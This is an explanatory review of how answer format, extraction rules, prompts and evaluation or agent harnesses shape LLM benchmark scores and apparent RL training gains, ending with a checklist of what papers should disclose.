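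In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, some of them interpretable. They trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its RL checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout training. RL mostly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, LaTeX delimiters and paragraph breaks, and weakened some features tied to the content of problems.

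They then amplified the strengthened features in the original model, without any RL. The share of replies that put the answer in the required tags or box rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. The RL model had reached 53.3% on format and 17.5% on strict accuracy, so amplifying these features was enough to reproduce the strict accuracy gain from a short training run. The change in lenient accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

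The table sets these results beside Lyu's. The narrower extractor is the one that depends on the required format:

| Study | Models and test | Gain, narrower extractor | Gain, broader extractor | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K, hash marks | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| Chang and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, GSM8K, hash marks | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
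| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after RL on GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | 23 | 5 | 78% |
| Du and colleagues | The same RL model, tested on MATH-500 | 13 | 3 | 77% |
| Lyu | Four 7B pairs, multiple choice | 22.5 | 4.0 | 82% |
| Lyu | Three 7B Qwen pairs, MATH-500 and GSM8K, boxes | 9.7 | 9.6 | 1% |

Answer format accounts for much of the training gain when the starting model seldom used the required format, and almost none when it already did. Chang and colleagues found the latter when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH with the boxed answer format it already used. Three runs gained 0 to 2.2 points under the strict scoring rule and almost exactly the same under the lenient one.

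Even if much of the early gain in training comes from answer format, real progress can still follow. About 86% of the feature strengthening that Du and colleagues measured happened in the first 50 steps. When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% before RL to 40.8%. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%, because nearly every reply had the required wrapper.

Worked examples gave similar results. On GSM8K, they raised the score of a model without RL from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RL achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. Much of the gain from RL on MATH-500 therefore went beyond what a few examples could provide.

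### Self-revision and task familiarity

Format can also distort comparisons that involve no training. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, studied models that review and revise their own answers. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content + format recovered − format lost

The content part covers questions where the extractor could read both the first and the revised answer. "Format recovered" covers questions where it could read only the revised answer, which was right, and "format lost" covers those where it could read only the first answer, which was right.

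In the 12 model-and-task combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format parts were generally larger than the content part. Prompt wording could change the sign of the total. One set of prompts led to long revisions that often ran out of tokens before stating an answer, so revising seemed to do harm. With improved prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first attempts, so revising seemed to help. The content part was small with both sets of prompts.

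Chen and colleagues also kept the written reasoning and forced the model to add a final answer in a readable form. In the median case, this closed 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. A model forced to answer can produce a different answer, so this isn't quite the same as reading one it had already given.

The two methods classify some gains differently, so their percentages are not comparable. In Lyu's pilot on MMLU, much of the fixed-extractor gain came from the RL model stating an answer more often. Lyu counts this as a gain in answers, while *The Calibration Floor* would count it as format. Both studies found that unreadable answers can account for most of a score change.

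Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured the effect of task familiarity, which is broader than answer format. They briefly trained every model, including the base model, with RL before testing it. The first stage used one example with a known answer. The second used the benchmark's questions without their answers and rewarded replies that matched the model's most common answer.

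In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.07 points higher than the base model. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and its RL version, the gap on MATH-500 shrank from 49.4 points to 5.75. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning kept a consistent advantage.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. Their results show that the base models could catch up with little labeled data, but the extra training was itself RL on math problems. If RL improves reasoning, it would have improved the base models' reasoning too, which would also shrink the gap. The models did about equally well on benchmark questions held out from the extra training, which is evidence against memorization but doesn't rule out this explanation. The published scores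 also came from several harnesses, so differences in evaluation may account for part of the original gap. Re-scoring stored replies avoids both problems, though it can't measure task familiarity.

### Whether readable answers are an improvement

Gains from answer format can still support some claims of improvement, because stating an answer readably is a useful skill. If a company's software reads only boxed answers, a model that boxes more of its correct answers is more useful to that company. The 30.6-point gain on ARC-Challenge would be real for that purpose.

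The reply is also right when the base model gives no clear answer. In Lyu's pilot on MMLU, a person reading the base model's output would often have found no clear choice. The RL model was more helpful because it answered more questions, though the answers it gave were hardly more accurate.

It doesn't support a claim that math training improved a model's knowledge or reasoning in other subjects. The base model in the runner example had already stated the correct option in a plain sentence, so putting the letter in a box gives a human reader no new information. Changing the extractor or the prompt can also provide the same benefit with much less effort. The MATH extractor found an answer in 32% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's multiple-choice replies, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found one in 93%. In the experiments with hash marks, rewording the prompt raised the small Qwen model's strict score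 from 11.1% to 54.4% before any RL.

A format gain also does not show that a model has become better at following format instructions in general. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to use hash marks instead. Before training, 95.45% of its replies had an answer after the hash marks. After training, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 in the fifth. Nearly all the replies without hash marks used a box instead, which suggests that the model in those four runs had learned a habit that overrode the user's request.

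A model can work out the right answer but write a wrong one in the requested format. In one test, a model trained on GSM8K to give its answer after hash marks was prompted to do the same on MATH-500. In 67 of 500 replies, it put the right answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. One reply correctly worked out −50 and then ended with `#### 50`.

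## Strict or lenient grading, and what a paper has to disclose (2024–2026)

A model may correctly work out that an answer is −50 but end its reply with `#### 50`. Whether that reply deserves credit depends on what the score is for. A student who follows the working gets the right answer, but software that reads the number after the hash marks does not. Evaluators disagree about how to grade such replies and about whether to test every model with the same prompt and settings.

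### Four policies and the questions they answer

The best argument for strict grading is that software often depends on a fixed format. A strict rule also takes little compute and gives no credit to a model that hedges by mentioning several answers. But it is a fair test only if the prompt asks for the format, and one of Lyu's two main prompts didn't. Without that instruction, a rule that accepts only boxed answers mostly measures whether a model happens to box them.

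Lenient grading suits the purpose of a benchmark like GSM8K, which is meant to test whether a model can solve math problems, not whether it types four hash marks before its answer. Rigid extraction can also rank the wrong model higher, as it did with Codestral and Dolphin-Mixtral in CodeTransBenchmark. However, a lenient grader has to interpret the output to decide what answer the model gave.

Using one harness for every model stops developers from choosing settings that favor their own. Using each model's recommended settings reflects how informed users will run it and avoids penalizing a model for a prompt that doesn't suit it. But this allows unequal effort, and a developer that tries fifty prompts for its own model and one for a rival's will probably find a gap.

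| Policy | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only the requested format | Will the reply work in software that expects this format? | Presenting the score as mathematical or coding ability |
| Recover the answer wherever it is | Did the model solve the problem? | Crediting an answer the model didn't settle on |
| One harness for all models | How do the models compare under these conditions? | The conditions suit some models better |
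| Recommended settings for each model | How well does each model do when used as advised? | Some models get more tuning than others |

Strict and lenient grading differ in how replies are read, whereas settings mostly affect how the model produces them. An evaluator can therefore tune the settings for each model and still grade all models the same way, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did with sampling settings in their survey of RL models. This seems the best default for measuring ability, provided that every model gets the same amount of tuning and that the tuning uses problems that aren't in the test.

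Evaluators can test every model under every setting instead of choosing between common and individual settings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two ways to compare AI agents. An evaluator can use one harness for all models, or run every model in every harness and count how often the ranking reverses. The second method also works for ordinary benchmarks. With two models and two prompts, it takes only four runs to see whether one model's lead depends on the prompt.

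### Reporting correctness and format separately

For grading, there is no need to choose at all, because the same stored replies can answer both questions. Suppose two models each answer 500 problems, and the prompt asks for a boxed answer:

| Replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, in a box | 300 | 370 |
| Right answer, not in a box | 120 | 10 |
| Wrong answer, in a box | 50 | 110 |
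| Wrong or missing answer, no box | 30 | 10 |

Model A answers 84% of the problems correctly and Model B 76%. Model A puts its answer in a box 70% of the time and Model B 96%. A strict grader would report only 60% for A and 74% for B, which reverses the order without showing that A lost points for unboxed answers. Someone choosing a model for software that reads boxed answers should still prefer B, at least until they have tried a better prompt for A.

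A paper should report all four counts (right and wrong answers, each with and without the required format), because the correctness and compliance rates don't determine the strict score. A model might follow the format mainly on easy problems, or mainly when it is wrong. For a training result, the four counts before and after training would show how many answers became right and how many were only put in a box.

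Requiring a specific answer format can change how many questions a model gets right. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested five chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Telling the models to answer exactly as "Answer:" plus a letter lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points compared with a free reply, and by 5 points on science and math subjects, probably because the instruction led the models to skip the working. A prompt that asks for the working first and the answer line last should avoid most of that loss, but it makes the answer harder to extract.

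### How far lenient grading can be trusted

Molfese and colleagues also measured that difficulty. People read 1,000 replies and noted which option each model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The table shows how well two automatic extractors agreed with them, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when two readers always agree:

| What the prompt asks for | 18 search patterns | xFinder, an 8B model trained to extract answers | Two people |
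|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer line | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Any reply | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning, then the answer line | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

Both extractors did worst on the last prompt, even though it specified the same answer line as the first. A format instruction alone therefore does not make long replies easy to grade.

Most of xFinder's serious errors came from replies that contradicted themselves. One model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues count such a reply as having no valid answer, but a strict rule would extract B, and a generous judge might credit A. To test this, they had another model rewrite replies so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, and xFinder flagged only 1.3% of them as invalid. These replies were artificial, so the figure doesn't measure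 how often this happens in a normal run. Still, the result shows that a paper using a lenient extractor needs to state how it scores contradictory replies.

Strict rules can fail far more badly on reasoning models. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five such models on GSM8K. They compared several extraction rules with a method they call answer regeneration, which gives the model its own reply again, followed by "Answer:", and has it write a short final answer. These are three of the models:

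| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule adapted from lm-evaluation-harness | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Flexible rule adapted from lm-evaluation-harness | 33.3% | 19.3% | 85.1% |
| Patterns such as "X is the answer" | 89.6% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Answer regeneration | 95.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |

The flexible rule puts R1-Qwen3-8B 52 points ahead of Qwen3-32B, while regeneration puts it 4 points behind. Jo and colleagues point out that regeneration usually ranks larger Qwen3 models above smaller ones, as one would expect. That is weak evidence for regeneration, since it assumes the ranking the benchmark is supposed to test. Their hand checks provide better evidence for regeneration, which matched the human reading much more often than the rules did on MMLU replies where the two methods disagreed.

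Regeneration also gives the model another chance to answer. On MMLU, 2.8% to 6.8% of replies, depending on the model, hit the length cap before the reasoning ended, and regeneration produced an answer for those too. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it wrote its own final answers and 72.5% when Jo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write them. Qwen3-8B may have read the replies more accurately, or it may have answered some of the questions itself.

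Letting another model do all the grading can be worse. In the same paper, three models graded Qwen3-32B's answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and gave scores of 3.1%, 49.5% and 93.9%. Some model-based graders do much better, including the one in the BERT-as-a-Judge study. But researchers can't tell from a grader's name alone whether it is reliable, so they need to check it against human labels on the models and questions they are evaluating.

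*Flaw or Artifact?* makes the most optimistic case for lenient grading, attributing much of the apparent effect of prompt wording to rigid scoring. It tested seven chat models with twelve wordings per benchmark. When four open models were scored rigidly on ARC-Challenge, their rankings under different wordings had an average correlation of 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings. When a model judged the answers, the average was 0.92. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading a written reply, so the two methods also tested the models in different ways.

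On MATH, the rigid method was a symbolic grader, and the correlations were almost the same, at 0.959 and 0.965, so a good rule-based grader was about as stable as the judge. Stability doesn't show that a grader is accurate, since one that rejected every answer would be perfectly stable.

Some of the sensitivity to prompt wording also comes from the models. When people graded GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions, only 68% of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve wordings. These changes mostly cancel out in the average score. For models without chat training, however, wording can also change the average, as meaningless filler text did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Better grading removes one source of error, but papers still need to disclose their prompts.

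### From general advice to a written standard

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues advised researchers to publish their exact prompts and code, release model outputs, report uncertainty, and avoid copying scores from papers that used a different implementation.

The Allen Institute for AI turned similar advice into a detailed standard a month later. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) began *OLMES* by collecting published scores on ARC-Challenge. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4% and 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but 67.6% and 78.6% in Meta's model card for Llama 3, so the gap between them was 0.8 points in the first source and 11 in the second. The leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while the model card used lettered options.

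OLMES fixes such choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each. It supplies five hand-picked examples per benchmark and the random seed used to sample questions. It also specifies a space before each option's letter, because many models encode a letter differently at the start of a line than after a space.

Small pretrained models often can't use lettered options, so the OLMES standard also allows scoring by the full answer text. Varying the format by model is sensible here because the choice is documented, and readers can see which format produced each score. But the 2024 version covers only multiple-choice questions for models without chat training, so it has no rules for extracting code or comparing mathematical expressions.

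### One settings appendix, line by line

A good recent appendix shows how much a careful paper can still leave open. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, propose a way for diffusion models to postpone uncertain tokens until more of the surrounding text is in place. They report an average improvement of 1.73 points over the usual method, which fills in text block by block. Their appendices describe the evaluation in unusual detail:

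| Part of the evaluation | What the paper states | What a second team would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Software | lm-evaluation-harness 0.4.8 with cleaning code from the Fast-dLLM project for three models; OpenCompass for a fourth, NBDiff | The Fast-dLLM commit, the OpenCompass version, and which program ran a fifth model, Dream-Instruct |
| HumanEval | No examples; join prompt and output, remove fences, extract the function with a syntax tree | How the extractor treats helpers and repeated definitions |
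| MBPP | Three examples, same cleaning | Whether the harness applied a chat template |
| MATH-500 | The full prompt; extract the box and simplify the expression | The exact comparison rule, and the chat template again |
| GSM8K | Five examples, and the harness's flexible score | The chat template again |
| Stop strings | None | Nothing |

The HumanEval and MBPP rows apply to the models that ran in lm-evaluation-harness. For NBDiff, the paper prints separate prompts without examples.

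The line about GSM8K is especially useful because it gives the exact field in the results file. The missing commit matters because two syntax-tree extractors can keep different functions from the same reply. Readers may be able to answer some of these questions from the code Shu and colleagues have released, but they would need to know that the released version produced the scores.

They also warn that leaving out stop strings may hurt Dream Base, a model without chat training that often keeps writing after its answer. Dream Base scored 13.8% on MBPP, compared with 55.0% for Dream-Instruct, and 13.8% is probably a poor estimate of its programming ability. Both the old and new decoding methods ran without stop strings, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but a method could still gain points by producing less extra text, without writing better functions. The new method raised Dream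 Base's score to 17.0%, or 16 more problems, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

Comparisons across the rows of the main results table are less reliable. LLaDA's 43.9% on HumanEval and NBDiff's 81.7% came from different harnesses with different prompts. Shu and colleagues also copied the scores of three competing methods from earlier papers. They present their own method as far better than one of these, Prophet, which has a copied score of 30.5% for LLaDA on HumanEval, although the ordinary block-by-block method scored 43.3% in their harness, only one problem fewer than their new method. Prophet may damage the model's answers, or its developers may have used a harness that rejected more of them. Rerunning Prophet in Shu and colleagues' harness would show which explanation is right.

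### A score that a user couldn't reproduce

Naming the harness and the task may not be enough to reproduce a score. In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user ran the latest lm-evaluation-harness on its task for the Open LLM Leaderboard's hard MATH problems but couldn't reproduce the leaderboard's score for NVIDIA's AceMath-1.5B-Instruct. The user gives the full command and asks for the exact commit and options the leaderboard used.

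The seven subject scores in the post total 392 correct answers out of 1,324, or 29.6%. The command doesn't turn on a chat template, although AceMath-Instruct is a chat model. The output lists four worked examples, whereas Hugging Face's account of its regrading with Math-Verify mentions five. The grader may also have differed, since the code labeled "latest" changes each week. Any of these could explain the mismatch, and the thread ends with the guess "Perhaps fixed glitch?" The user had saved the model's replies, so re-scoring them would have been an easy first test. Anyone who also had the leaderboard's replies could have found where the two runs first diverged.

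### What a paper should disclose

A configuration file, a code commit and the stored replies would cover most of the following list. Each item has changed a published result or its interpretation:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's version and the problems used | One model solved 63% of 100 MBPP problems before editors clarified them and 79% afterwards |
| The whole prompt as the model received it, with template, system message and examples | Removing the chat template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 18 points on MATH-500 |
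| Output cap, stop strings and sampling settings | A cap of 256 tokens instead of 1,024 cost Qwen3-8B 42 points on GSM8K |
| Extraction and cleaning code, with the commit | Codestral gained 33 points on code translation from a better extractor |
| The grader, its version and its settings | Scores for Qwen models more than doubled when the Open LLM Leaderboard switched to Math-Verify |
| The share of replies with no readable answer, and how the score treats them | One extractor could read 32% of a base model's multiple-choice replies and another 93% |
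| The number of runs and their spread | Changing only the random seed moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points |
| Where each baseline score came from | Two published baselines for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 were 15 points apart |
| For a training gain, both models' scores under a second grader | A small Qwen chat model gained 64 points on GSM8K under a strict rule and 5 under a lenient one |

The stored replies are the most valuable of these, because other people can use them to correct grading mistakes that the developers missed. Researchers who are short of space should cut the prose description of the harness before the link to the replies.

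### Agent benchmarks

Coding agents add another layer, the agent harness, which gives a model tools and lets it work in a loop. On SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real software project. The evaluation harness accepts the fix only as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines, and then runs the project's tests. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose agent harness OpenClaw on similar tasks, using two adapters with the same model. With the minimal adapter, the model typed the patch into its final reply, and OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files and a program produced the patch, and OpenClaw solved 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) Many hand-typed patches failed because of a wrong line number or a missing line break, much as a correct math answer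 can be marked wrong because it isn't boxed. The full adapter also changed the prompt and the workspace, so the patch format may not account for the whole 52-point difference.

Once the adapters work, the differences between agent harnesses are less consistent. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models and found that none was best for every model, though it ran each combination only once. A vendor's own harness doesn't always improve its model's score. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with a simple shared harness, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their developers' own harnesses.

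Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same setup as a control, which most such studies don't do. They tested seven models in three agent harnesses, and no harness led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the agent harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. Changing the model altered 26%. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' view that the agent harness often matters more than the model, at least for these three mature products.

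Scores still depended on the particular pairing of model and agent harness. The agent harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably in part because it didn't resume replies that hit the output cap. With a DeepSeek model, it led one of them by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An agent paper therefore has to disclose the adapter and the agent harness's version and limits, and report at least one rerun. Liu and Han calculate that with only 45 tasks, a single comparison would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time.
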